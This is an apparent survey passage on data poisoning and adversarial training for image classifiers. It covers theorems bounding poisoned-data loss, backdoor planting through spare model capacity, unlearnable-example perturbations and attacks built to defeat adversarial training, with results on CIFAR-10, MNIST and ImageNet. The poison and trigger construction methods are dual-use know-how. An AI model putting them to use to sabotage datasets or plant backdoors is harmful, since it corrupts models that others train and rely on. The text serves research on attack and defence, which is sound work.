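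Tao and colleagues state this as their Theorem 1, for whole data distributions instead of finite training sets. They define the distance between two distributions as the furthest any example has to move to turn one into the other, and treat a changed label as an infinite distance. Adversarial loss on the poisoned distribution then equals the highest ordinary loss on any distribution within $\varepsilon$ of it. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) likewise describes adversarial training as a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest loss over a set of distributions. Tao and colleagues leave to future work a bound on how well a model trained on a finite sample generalises to new inputs.

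If the trainer's budget is smaller than the attacker's, the ball may miss the clean input and the bound can fail. In the pixel example, a trainer with a budget of 0.01 searches only from 0.52 to 0.54. If the trainer's budget is too large, the bound still holds but may be useless. In the extreme case, the inner step can turn every photograph into the same grey square, so no model can do better than guess. With two equally common classes, the lowest adversarial loss is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the theorem guarantees only that the clean loss will be no worse than that of random guessing.

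The inner search also has to find the true maximum loss. Projected gradient descent may find a smaller one, so the loss the trainer measures can be lower than the real bound.

Even with the right budget, the bound may be high. The poisoned input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one, and adversarial training searches within $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned input, so every input it tries lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the clean one. If some available model classifies the clean data well under all changes up to $2\varepsilon$, the lowest adversarial loss on the poisoned data will be no higher than that model's worst loss under those changes. If no such model exists, the attacker may be able to ruin the training.

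Suppose all cats sit at 1 on a number line and all dogs at −1. If both budgets are 0.4, the attacker can move the cats to 0.6 and the dogs to −0.6. The trainer then searches from 0.2 to 1 for cats and from −1 to −0.2 for dogs, and a boundary at 0 still separates them. If both budgets are 0.6, the attacker can move the cats to 0.4 and the dogs to −0.4, and the two search ranges overlap between −0.2 and 0.2. No model can classify both ranges correctly, so the lowest possible adversarial error is 50%. A model that labels everything "cat" achieves this error, so adversarial training could return it even though the clean data are easy to classify.

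A poison that keeps the adversarial loss high is therefore consistent with the theorem. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reported that training noise called ADVIN degraded both adversarial and ordinary training.

### A worked example with weak features

Tao and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough to calculate by hand. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One robust feature has mean $y$, and $d$ weak features each have mean $\eta y$, with $\eta = 0.01$. Every feature has independent noise with standard deviation 1. A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights $w$, adds them up and predicts the sign. Its accuracy on clean data is

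$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|}\right), \qquad \mu = (1, \eta, \dots, \eta),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

With $d = 10{,}000$, the product $d\eta^2$ is 1, so the weak features together are as informative as the robust one. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can reverse each weak feature, moving its mean from $0.01y$ to $-0.01y$, or strengthen it to $0.03y$. The trainer uses the same budget.

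| Training | Weight on the robust feature, and on each weak one | $w\cdot\mu \,/\, \|w\|$ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean data | 1, and 0.01 | $(1+1)/\sqrt{1+1} = 1.41$ | 92% |
| Ordinary, weak features reversed | 1, and −0.01 | $(1-1)/\sqrt{1+1} = 0$ | 50% |
| Adversarial, weak features reversed | 1, and 0 | $1/1 = 1$ | 84% |
| Ordinary, weak features strengthened | 1, and 0.03 | $(1+3)/\sqrt{1+9} = 1.26$ | 90% |
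| Adversarial, weak features strengthened | 0.98, and 0.01 | $(0.98+1)/\sqrt{0.96+1} = 1.41$ | 92% |

Reversing the features defeats ordinary training because the bad classifier is 92% accurate on the poisoned data, while the classifier that uses only the robust feature is 84% accurate. Under adversarial loss, the robust-only classifier does better. The inner step can lower a classifier's average score by 0.02 times the sum of its absolute weights. For the bad classifier that sum is 101, so the average score falls from 2 to −0.02 and the adversarial error is about 51%. For the robust-only classifier, the average score falls from 1 to 0.98 and the adversarial error is 16.4%. Its clean error is 15.9%, just under the ceiling set by Theorem 1.

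Adversarial training does not recover the last 8 percentage points. The classifier that is best on clean data has an adversarial error of about 92% on the reversed data, so the trainer cannot tell that it is the right one. The defence matters more when the attacker has more weak features to reverse. With 40,000 of them, ordinary training on the reversed data gives 9% clean accuracy, while the robust feature alone gives 84%.

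The same arithmetic shows how the wrong budget lowers accuracy. In this example, the inner step shrinks the mean of every feature towards zero by an amount equal to the trainer's budget. Against reversed features, a budget of 0.005 only halves the misleading signal, and clean accuracy is about 67%. A budget of 0.01 removes the signal, so here the trainer needs only half the attacker's budget. Against strengthened features, a budget of 0.03 erases useful information and lowers accuracy from 92% to 84%.

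These are the best linear classifiers with unlimited data. Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training also restored much of the lost accuracy on images.

A model can keep its clean accuracy and still lose the resistance to evasion that adversarial training normally provides. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who strengthens every feature by $\varepsilon$, including the robust one. If the inner step of adversarial training has the same budget, it cancels the poison exactly, and training returns the classifier that is best on clean data. With the numbers above, this classifier scores 92% on clean inputs but only about 49% under an evasion attack of size 0.02, compared with about 84% for the classifier that uses only the robust feature.

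To get that classifier, the trainer needs a budget of $\varepsilon + \eta$, here 0.03. For any data distribution, a budget of $2\varepsilon$ is enough to bound the loss under evasion, because a clean input that an evasion attacker moves by $\varepsilon$ still lies within $2\varepsilon$ of its poisoned copy. As before, the bound may be high.

### Spare capacity and backdoors

Backdoor attacks exploit inputs that clean data never cover. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) worked out when such attacks are possible against a learner that picks any available rule with the lowest training error. The paper assumes two classes and at least one available rule that labels all clean data correctly. The attacker adds dirty-label poison, which consists of random examples from one class that are given the wrong label and a trigger that does not change their true class.

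Whether the attack can work depends on the problem's memorisation capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the learner could assign any combination of labels while still agreeing with the true rule on clean data. It lies between zero and the VC dimension, and depends on both the data and the available rules.

Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean photograph. A linear classifier can then give that pixel any weight without changing its predictions on clean photographs. Suppose also that clean photographs get scores between −5 and 5, and that a positive score means "cat". An attacker can set the pixel to 0.1 in some dog photographs and label them "cat". A weight of 100 on the pixel adds 10 to their scores, which is enough to make the classifier label any dog photograph with the altered pixel "cat". The learner fits the clean data and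 the poison perfectly, and the model has a backdoor.

More generally, if the inputs have $D$ dimensions but clean data occupy only $s$ of them, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least $D - s$. When $D$ is large enough compared with $s$, even a trigger in a random direction works with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like.

At the other extreme, suppose clean inputs fill a solid convex region, and every rule is a straight boundary that crosses the region's interior and passes through the same fixed point. Any change to the boundary misclassifies some clean inputs, so the memorisation capacity is zero. Rules more flexible than the task requires can have spare capacity even when data cover the whole space. If inputs are spread evenly along a line and the rule may switch between "cat" and "dog" more often than necessary, two extra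 switches can isolate a single point and change its label.

Manoj and Blum proved that spare capacity is necessary and sufficient for a backdoor in this setting, provided that the capacity lies in sets of inputs that an allowed trigger can produce. With a capacity of $k$ on such sets, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the VC dimension and the desired attack success rate, but not on the number of clean examples, so the required poisoning rate approaches zero as the clean dataset grows.

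This result differs from the limits on malicious noise, where the attacker needed as many poisoned examples as there were clean examples of the disputed input. Here the clean data contain no dogs with the trigger, so no clean example contradicts the poisoned ones. More clean data would help only if they reached the unused dimensions. The proof applies only to learners that minimise training error over all the available rules. If the trigger is smaller than the gap between the classes, a learner that must also keep that gap wide cannot fit a heavily poisoned set perfectly, and the remaining training error can be a sign of poisoning.

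### Detecting and filtering backdoors

Adversarial training can supply examples, missing from the clean data, that contradict the poisoned ones. If the inner step is allowed to add the trigger, it will produce photographs of dogs that have the trigger but keep the label "dog". The poisoned data contains similar photographs labelled "cat", so no rule can fit both.

Manoj and Blum proved that a trainer who has enough clean examples and minimises adversarial loss over all allowed triggers will get either a low loss and a classifier that resists the backdoor, or a high loss, which is a reason to reject the dataset. The trainer must know the set of allowed triggers, though not which one the attacker chose, and must be able to find the true minimum. Manoj and Blum note that finding it may be computationally intractable.

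A trainer who rejects a poisoned dataset still has no model, and the obvious remedy is to delete the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum asked whether another kind of learner could avoid having to do this. They compared two tasks. In backdoor filtering, the trainer removes enough poisoned examples that adversarial training on the remaining data gives low adversarial loss on new clean data. In robust generalisation, the trainer only has to produce a classifier with that low loss, by any method.

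A trainer with a good filter can solve robust generalisation directly by filtering the data first and then running adversarial training. The proof covers training sets in which up to a third of the examples are poisoned.

The converse is less obvious. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, a doctoral thesis that restates these results, sets out the procedure:

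1. Minimise adversarial loss on the whole training set, and keep all the data if the loss is already low.
2. Otherwise, split the data at random into two halves and run the robust learner on each.
3. Use each classifier to check the half it was not trained on, and delete every example whose label it disagrees with.

A robust classifier still classifies a dog with the trigger as a dog, so its prediction differs from the poisoned label "cat". Suppose a set contains 9,000 clean examples and 1,000 poisoned ones, and each classifier gets the true class wrong for 1% of each kind. The procedure would delete about 990 poisoned examples and 90 clean ones.

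The equivalence between robust learning and filtering is only approximate. The proof that robust learning makes filtering possible covers poisoning rates up to one sixth, and it needs a learner that can tolerate twice the actual rate. The result is information-theoretic, and it extends to efficient algorithms only if the trainer can minimise adversarial loss efficiently, which is possible for linear classifiers with some sets of perturbations. Under these assumptions, any method that reliably learns a backdoor-resistant classifier could also find most of the poison, so a trainer cannot avoid the difficulty of filtering by choosing a better learner.

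### A test on handwritten digits

Manoj and Blum tried the detection idea on MNIST. They took images of every digit except a target digit, drew a faint "X" in the top left corner, relabelled the images as the target and added them to the training set. The "X" changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained a small convolutional network for two passes through the data, once normally and once adversarially with a budget of 0.3 and 40 search steps. These are their results with 0 as the target digit:

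| Poisoned share of training set | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Clean test error, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Error on unaltered training set, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Adversarial error on training set, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |

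With ordinary training, the network learned the backdoor completely at a 5% poisoning rate, with a clean test error of only 1%. Adversarial training almost eliminated the backdoor. Results were similar for the other nine target digits, with attack success of 3% to 6% at the highest poisoning rate. The error on the unaltered training set was close to 2 or 3 percentage points above the share of poisoned examples, as expected if the network learned the digits but fit almost none of the poisoned examples.

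The conditions favoured the defence. The "X" fell within the budget of the adversarial training, and Manoj and Blum chose MNIST because networks can become fairly robust on it. Even so, the warning signal was weak at low poisoning rates. At a 5% rate, adversarial error on the training set rose only from 9% to 13%, and a trainer without a clean dataset would not know that 9% was normal. Harder tasks have a much higher baseline error. In 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network misclassified about half of the attacked test images even without poisoned training data.

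Manoj's thesis reprints this experiment rather than independently replicating it. Manoj and Blum point out that the detection theorem does not automatically cover deep networks, because its assumptions about generalisation may not hold for them.

### What the proofs assume

Theorem 1 holds even if the attacker alters every training example, while Manoj and Blum's detection theorem requires a substantial clean sample. But Theorem 1 requires correct labels. If an attacker relabels a dog as "cat", the trainer's ball still contains the clean photograph, but the trainer computes its loss against the wrong label. If the attacker relabels a share $\alpha$ of the examples, the clean error can exceed the adversarial error by at most $\alpha$. This bound is little help against a backdoor, which barely affects clean error.

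Adversarial training can also fail when the trigger changes pixels by more than the perturbation budget allows. A bright yellow square can change a pixel by most of its range, while a common budget for colour images is 8/255, or about 3% of that range. With that budget, the inner step never adds a yellow square to a dog, so it produces no examples that contradict the poison. Raising the budget for every pixel enough to allow the square would also let the inner step turn cats into dogs.

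Manoj and Blum's framework can include large triggers, because the set of allowed changes need not be a uniform pixel budget. It might contain every possible change to one five-by-five corner. But the trainer then has to guess where the trigger will be, and the changes must never alter an image's correct label. Tao and colleagues made a similar choice when they used adversarial training to stop networks relying on a digit attached to each photograph. It worked when they let the inner step change the digit freely but not the photograph, whereas earlier researchers had failed with a uniform budget.

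Adversarial training with a small pixel budget could therefore strengthen a backdoor with a large trigger without contradicting either theorem. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training did strengthen backdoors.

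## Experiments with adversarial training when every training example is slightly altered

Anyone who publishes a dataset can alter every example before releasing it, which few attackers could do to someone else's dataset.

A firm could, for example, sabotage a competitor by releasing subtly damaged data in the hope that the competitor trains on it. Tao and colleagues mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab poisoned competing products, which the company denied.

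Slightly altering every example can also protect data from being used for training. Companies have scraped photographs from the internet to train commercial face recognition systems. A photo-sharing site could add faint patterns to its users' pictures so that scraped copies are useless for training. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that this would also preserve the site's data advantage over its competitors. Huang and colleagues named such pictures "unlearnable examples" in 2021.

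The mathematics is the same in both cases, but papers on protection often use "defender" for the person who adds the patterns. Here that person is always called the poisoner, and the person who trains on the data is called the trainer.

### Six perturbations on CIFAR-10

In 2021, Tao and colleagues altered every training image in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on them. The poisoner could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255, and adversarial training used the same budget.

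They made adversarial perturbations by starting with a normally trained network and changing each image until that network mistook it for another class. All images of a given class were changed toward the same wrong class and kept their correct labels. Hypocritical perturbations instead make the image easier for the network to classify correctly. In the shared versions, every image of a class gets the same pattern. The random pattern is made without a network. The sixth perturbation, by Feng and colleagues, comes from a neural network trained to generate harmful changes.

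The table gives accuracy on clean test images. "Random noise" means that the trainer added random changes of up to 8/255 during training.

| Perturbation of the training images | Standard training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Feng and colleagues' generator | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |
| Adversarial | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Hypocritical | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
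| Adversarial, one pattern per class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| Hypocritical, one pattern per class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

Several of these poisons reduced the accuracy of standard training to about 10%, the level expected from guessing. Adversarial training stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of its accuracy on clean data. Most of its shortfall from 94.6% arises because adversarial training lowers accuracy even without poison.

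The damage did not depend on how much computation the poisoner used. Feng and colleagues' generator took 7,412 minutes to run, about five days, but the random patterns, which took about six seconds, lowered accuracy more.

Random noise helped so little because it mostly cancels out. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a class pattern moves each value up or down by 8 steps, and the network detects the pattern by adding up how far each value has moved in the expected direction, for a total of 24,576. Random noise of up to 8 steps per value typically shifts that total by about 260, or 1%. The inner step of adversarial training moves every value against the pattern, so it can bring the total to zero with changes of up to 8 steps.

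Networks adversarially trained on hypocritical data scored higher than those adversarially trained on clean data. Based on the worked example with strengthened weak features, the reason may be that the poison offsets part of the inner step, so the network keeps using some non-robust features that help on clean images. Such a network should also be easier to fool with an evasion attack.

### What a network learns from altered images

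A network can fit poisoned training images almost perfectly and still misclassify most of the same images without the perturbations. Fowl and colleagues added adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255 to training images and trained a new ResNet-18 on the perturbed images. It correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned images but only 6.2% of the clean originals. Its accuracy on clean test images was also about 6%, which is below chance.

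Accuracy below chance suggests that the network has learned something systematic and wrong. Fowl and colleagues argue that a dog photograph altered so that a network classifies it as a cat contains real cat features that people don't notice. The photograph is still labeled "dog", so the new network learns to associate those features with dogs. When it is then given an unaltered photograph of a cat, it detects the same features and classifies the photograph as a dog.

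Two experiments support this. When the researchers altered every image in a given class towards the same wrong class, the new network confused exactly those pairs of classes. When they relabelled the altered images with the classes that the original network assigned to them, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6% to 76%. A trainer can't use this remedy, because it requires the network that made the perturbations, and training that network takes clean data.

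Fowl and colleagues also compared defences against a version of the attack that alters the images in each class towards one wrong class. Adversarial training reached 83.0% accuracy, which agrees well with Tao and colleagues' results. DP-SGD reached 24.6%, Mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels) 15.9%, blurring the images 11.9%, and adding random noise 6.6%.

### What the defence costs

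The usual objection to adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy. Fowl and colleagues point to ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where it lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on clean data from 76.1% to 47.9%. They expect a further loss on poisoned data. With standard training, however, their perturbations of only 4/255 cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 66.6% to 3.6%. A trainer who suspects that ImageNet data is poisoned could therefore have to choose between adversarial training, which would lose over a third of the model's accuracy, and standard training, which could lose nearly all of it.

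A smaller defensive budget makes this choice much easier. Theorem 1 assumes that the trainer's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's, but this condition is sufficient, not necessary. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with several budgets. Both poisons in the table, Fowl and colleagues' class-by-class perturbation and Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise, have a budget of 8/255.

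| Trainer's budget | 0 (standard) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 94.7% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 90.9% | 89.5% |
| Fowl and colleagues' perturbation | 22.5% | 92.2% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 13.2% | 22.1% | 71.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% |

Adversarial training with a budget one eighth of the poisoner's reached 92.2% accuracy against Fowl and colleagues' perturbation, only 2.5 points below standard training on clean data. On 100 classes of ImageNet, adversarial training on poisoned data with the same budget reached 75.1%, compared with 80.7% for standard training on clean data. The 28-point loss on full ImageNet is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy this defence must lose.

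However, the best budget depends on the poison, and a trainer who chose 1/255 against error-minimising noise would still get a useless model. Tao and colleagues found the same variation when they measured perturbations by their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Their poisons had length 0.5. The best budget was about 0.4 for the shared adversarial and hypocritical patterns and 0.25 for the versions specific to each image, while about 0.1 largely neutralised the random patterns. Larger budgets reduced accuracy slightly.

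A trainer with a small set of trustworthy test images can try several perturbation budgets and keep the model that scores best on those images. Standard training can be one of the candidates, so the trainer can avoid the accuracy lost to the defence when there is no poison. Held-out images from the same poisoned source would not work for this test, because they would carry the same patterns and a model that had learned those patterns would score well on them.

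Poisoners can try to raise the necessary budget. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) designed patterns that networks learn very easily. Each value in the pattern is a weighted sum of the eight values before it in a three-by-three window, and each class has its own weights. A small filter is enough to detect a class's pattern, because subtracting the weighted sum from the next value gives exactly zero. The rule does not depend on the images, so the poisoner needs no network or other data.

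With standard training, a ResNet-18 reached 11.8% on CIFAR-10 with these patterns, and Mixup and similar alterations of the images did not help. The perturbations had length 1. The results of adversarial training on the same measure were:

| Trainer's budget | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 87.1% | 84.8% | 81.2% | 77.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 70.7% | 84.8% | 83.0% | 79.1% |
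| Autoregressive patterns | 33.2% | 57.1% | 81.3% | 79.1% |

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget half the poisoner's again removed nearly all the damage, but accuracy was only 81%, compared with 94% for standard training on clean data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe it as desirable for a poison to remain effective until the training budget is large enough to reduce accuracy by itself.

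### Attacks designed for adversarially trained models

The poisons described so far were designed for standard training. Three other attacks target adversarial training, and what their results prove depends a good deal on their perturbation budgets.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) started from the observation that networks trained in the standard way supply mostly non-robust features, which adversarial training ignores. Its attack, ADVIN, therefore takes its perturbations from a network that is itself undergoing adversarial training. The poisoner assigns each class a fixed wrong class, such as the next one in the list, and alternates between two steps:

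1. Change each image so that the network sees the wrong class.
2. Train the network adversarially to give that wrong answer for the altered images.

The loop stops when the network assigns 99% of the images to their intended wrong classes. The poisoner then publishes the images with their correct labels. Images with the same label need to share a wrong class, because adversarial training still worked when the wrong class varied among them.

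ADVIN poisoned the training images with a perturbation budget of 32/255, while adversarial training used a budget of 8/255. The poisoning reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 85.1% to 56.5%. Training still appeared unusually successful, because the network correctly classified more than 95% of the poisoned training images even under attack, compared with about 70% when trained on clean data.

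This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the trainer's budget was only a quarter of the poisoner's. Raising the trainer's budget to 16/255 closed most of the gap, giving 67.4% accuracy with poisoned data and 67.9% with clean data. The theorem requires the trainer to match the poisoner's budget of 32/255, but at that budget even clean data gave only 34.5%, so a large enough poison can make the guarantee impractical even though it still holds.

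A larger perturbation is also easier to see. The limit of 32/255 allows each colour value to change by an eighth of its range, four times the usual limit for colour images. However, size alone was not enough to defeat adversarial training, since error-minimising noise with the same limit lowered its performance by only about 10%.

Fu and colleagues modified error-minimising noise instead. The original version alters each image to make the training loss as small as possible, on the theory that a network learns little from an example it already gets right. Adversarial training defeats it by raising the loss again. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for noise $p_i$ that keeps the loss low even after the trainer's change $\delta_i$. For each image, the poisoner solves

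$$\min_{\|p_i\| \le \varepsilon_p} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon_t} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + p_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_p$ is the poisoner's budget and $\varepsilon_t$ is the training budget that the poisoner expects. Between rounds, the poisoner trains the network $f_\theta$ on the images with both changes. The poisoner also averages the result over random crops and flips of the images. Without this averaging, ordinary cropping and flipping during adversarial training restored accuracy to about 92% at a training budget of 2/255.

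With a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255, the modified noise cut clean accuracy from 89.5% to 48.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.5% to 27.1% on CIFAR-100. The effect varied by network. A DenseNet-121 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 still reached 81.5%, close to the 83.3% it reached with clean data.

Fu and colleagues explain, by the same argument as Theorem 1, that the poisoner needs a larger budget than the trainer because otherwise the trainer's inner step can undo any noise. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), which addresses the same problem, also assumes that the poisoner has the larger budget.

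In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) limited both the attacker's and the defender's perturbations to 8/255. Their attack lowered the clean accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by 13.31%, seven times as much as earlier poisons did under these conditions. They say this loss is equivalent to discarding 83% of the training data, which would leave about 8,500 of the 50,000 images.

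Wen and colleagues' attack makes the classes hard to tell apart, whereas Fu and colleagues' noise makes the images look too easy to classify. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of the attack, both of which use the average position of each class in a network's internal representation. One pushes every image away from the average of its own class, and the other pulls it towards the average of the nearest other class. Images from different classes then share features, which Wen and colleagues call entangled features.

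Of the three attacks, this one comes closest to contradicting Theorem 1, but it contradicts only a stronger belief that had developed from the theorem. According to Wen and colleagues, researchers generally agreed that poison could hardly harm an adversarially trained model whose training budget was at least as large as the poison's. The theorem gives little protection if the poisoner keeps the adversarial loss high by moving the classes closer together.

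Even without poison, the theorem gives only a loose bound on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 gets about 30% of its training images wrong under attack, so the theorem allows up to 30% error on the unaltered versions. Typical clean test error is about 15%. Adding 13 points would bring it to 28%, still within the bound for training images. Poisoners can exploit this looseness on any task where adversarial training leaves a high loss.

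The table compares the budgets on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Poisoner's budget | Trainer's budget | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned and poisoned | Does Theorem 1 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 8/255 | 85.1%, 56.5% | No, the trainer's budget is too small |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 16/255 | 67.9%, 67.4% | No, but the damage is nearly gone |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 8/255 | 4/255 | 89.5%, 48.2% | No, the trainer's budget is too small |
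| Entangled features | 8/255 | 8/255 | A drop of 13.31% | Yes, but the bound is loose |

The largest accuracy losses all occur when the poisoner and trainer have unequal budgets. This can happen in practice because a trainer rarely knows the poisoner's budget, and every increase in the training budget has drawbacks. With equal budgets, adversarial training preserves most of a model's accuracy, though Wen and colleagues report that their attack also works against larger training budgets and on unfamiliar networks.

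### Poison that raises clean accuracy

In theory, poison can remove a model's resistance to evasion attacks without lowering its clean accuracy. Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in 2022 with hypocritical perturbations. They made the perturbations with a network that had undergone light adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. Such a network uses slightly robust features, and these worked better as poison than the features of a normally trained network.

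The poison had a budget of 8/255. The last column uses AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong evasion attacks, with the same budget.

| Training data | Trainer's budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| With error-minimising noise | 8/255 | 83.7% | 47.3% |
| With hypocritical perturbations | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| With hypocritical perturbations | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

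The poisoned model gained 6 points of accuracy on clean images and lost almost 12 under attack, so a trainer who checked only clean accuracy would think it was the better model. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, street-number photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet, and in five other network designs, none of which the poisoner had used to make the perturbations.

Theorem 1 does not cover this attack, because it bounds the loss on clean images, which the attack did not raise. Tao and colleagues had proved that a training budget twice the poisoner's is always enough to bound the loss under evasion, and in the experiment a budget of 14/255, or 1.75 times the poisoner's, fully restored robustness. Clean accuracy was about 8 points lower than the poisoned model's, but only about 2 points lower than that of a model trained on clean data. Random noise and blurring during training helped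 less.

ADVIN damaged robustness far more. At a training budget of 8/255, accuracy under a standard evasion attack fell from 51.7% to 0.6%. But its poison was four times as large, and clean accuracy also fell, which would have alerted a trainer who had clean test images.

### Protecting data from a trainer who moves last

A perturbation used for sabotage has to make the final model bad, while one used to protect data only has to keep that data from adding anything to what the trainer already has.

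Under standard training, Fowl and colleagues' perturbation reduced accuracy to about 6% when it covered all of CIFAR-10. When 10% of the images were clean, accuracy was 85.3%, so the poison mostly failed to sabotage the model. It still mostly protected the perturbed images from being useful for training, because the clean 10% alone gave 82.3% and the other 45,000 images added only 3 points.

Adversarial training can reverse that success. Fu and colleagues left 20% of CIFAR-10 clean and added their robust noise to the rest. At an adversarial training budget of 2/255, including the protected images did not improve accuracy, which was 83.4% without them and 83.0% with them. At 4/255, including them raised accuracy from 79.4% to 88.1%, close to the 89.5% from an entirely clean dataset. When the same noise covered every image, it had held accuracy to 48.2%. A test on fully poisoned data can therefore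 greatly overstate how well a perturbation protects data that a trainer will mix with other sources.

Protecting one person's photographs may be easier than protecting a random part of a dataset, because the trainer may have no clean pictures of that person. When Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of selected people in a face recognition dataset, accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. Adversarial training is harder to defeat than ordinary training in this setting too. With ADVIN applied to photographs of ten people, an adversarially trained model still identified 40.8% of test images correctly, compared with 81.3% without the poison and about 10% expected from guessing.

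Timing also favours the trainer, who can wait for a better method, whereas the owner of a public photograph cannot change the perturbation in copies that others have saved. A saboteur has an easier task than the owner, because the poison has to work only against the procedure the victim uses at the time.

*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) found that networks learn both the image and the perturbation early in training. The early layers then come to rely on the perturbation and pass misleading signals to the deeper ones. The paper introduced progressive staged training, which adapts the training process to prevent this. It defeated all the leading unlearnable-example methods of the time.

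Poisoners have adapted to this kind of training. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* describes a method that hides whole meaningful images inside the published ones, because common alterations of the training images easily disrupt fainter, low-level patterns. Another method models the contest as a game and computes the poisoner's best move against a trainer who will respond to it. But the survey also reports that a trainer can sometimes recover the performance of a model trained on unlearnable data by slightly perturbing its weights after training. A poison can therefore pass the usual test, low accuracy straight after training, and still leave usable information in the model.

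## Experiments with adversarial training on data that contain a backdoor

Delusive perturbations are small and usually cover the whole training set. A backdoor attacker alters far fewer images, but can make the trigger too strong for adversarial training to erase. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one normally and one adversarially. The backdoor worked far better in the adversarially trained networks.

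### Small triggers on correctly labelled images

Weng and colleagues used clean-label poison. They chose a target class, pasted a small patch into the bottom right corner of some of its images, and left the labels unchanged. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, under 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. Stronger clean-label attacks use a second network to make the trigger easier to learn. Weng and colleagues omitted this step because it could have interfered with the adversarial training.

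They poisoned 5% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is about half of the target class. They also poisoned half of the target class in ImageNet, but because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, this was only 0.05% of the training images. The perturbation budget for adversarial training was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under evasion attack | Attack success rate |
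|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The increase persisted when they weakened the attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised attack success from 31% to 70% with a single-pixel trigger, from 31% to 95% with the trigger in a random corner, and from 15% to 89% with only 1% of the images poisoned. An attacker with 500 poisoned images therefore succeeded more often against the adversarially trained network than an attacker with 2,500 did against the ordinary one.

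Other robust training methods had the same effect. Interval bound propagation computes the range of outputs that changes within the budget could produce, and trains the network on the worst of them. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the images poisoned, it raised attack success from 82% to 100%, while clean accuracy fell from 89% to 51%. *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models* (2020) also reported an average attack success rate of 96% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using both localised triggers and triggers spread over the image.

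### Why the trigger becomes easier to learn

Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the model's greater reliance on robust features after adversarial training. A bright patch is a robust feature, and the attacker has made it predictive of the target class.

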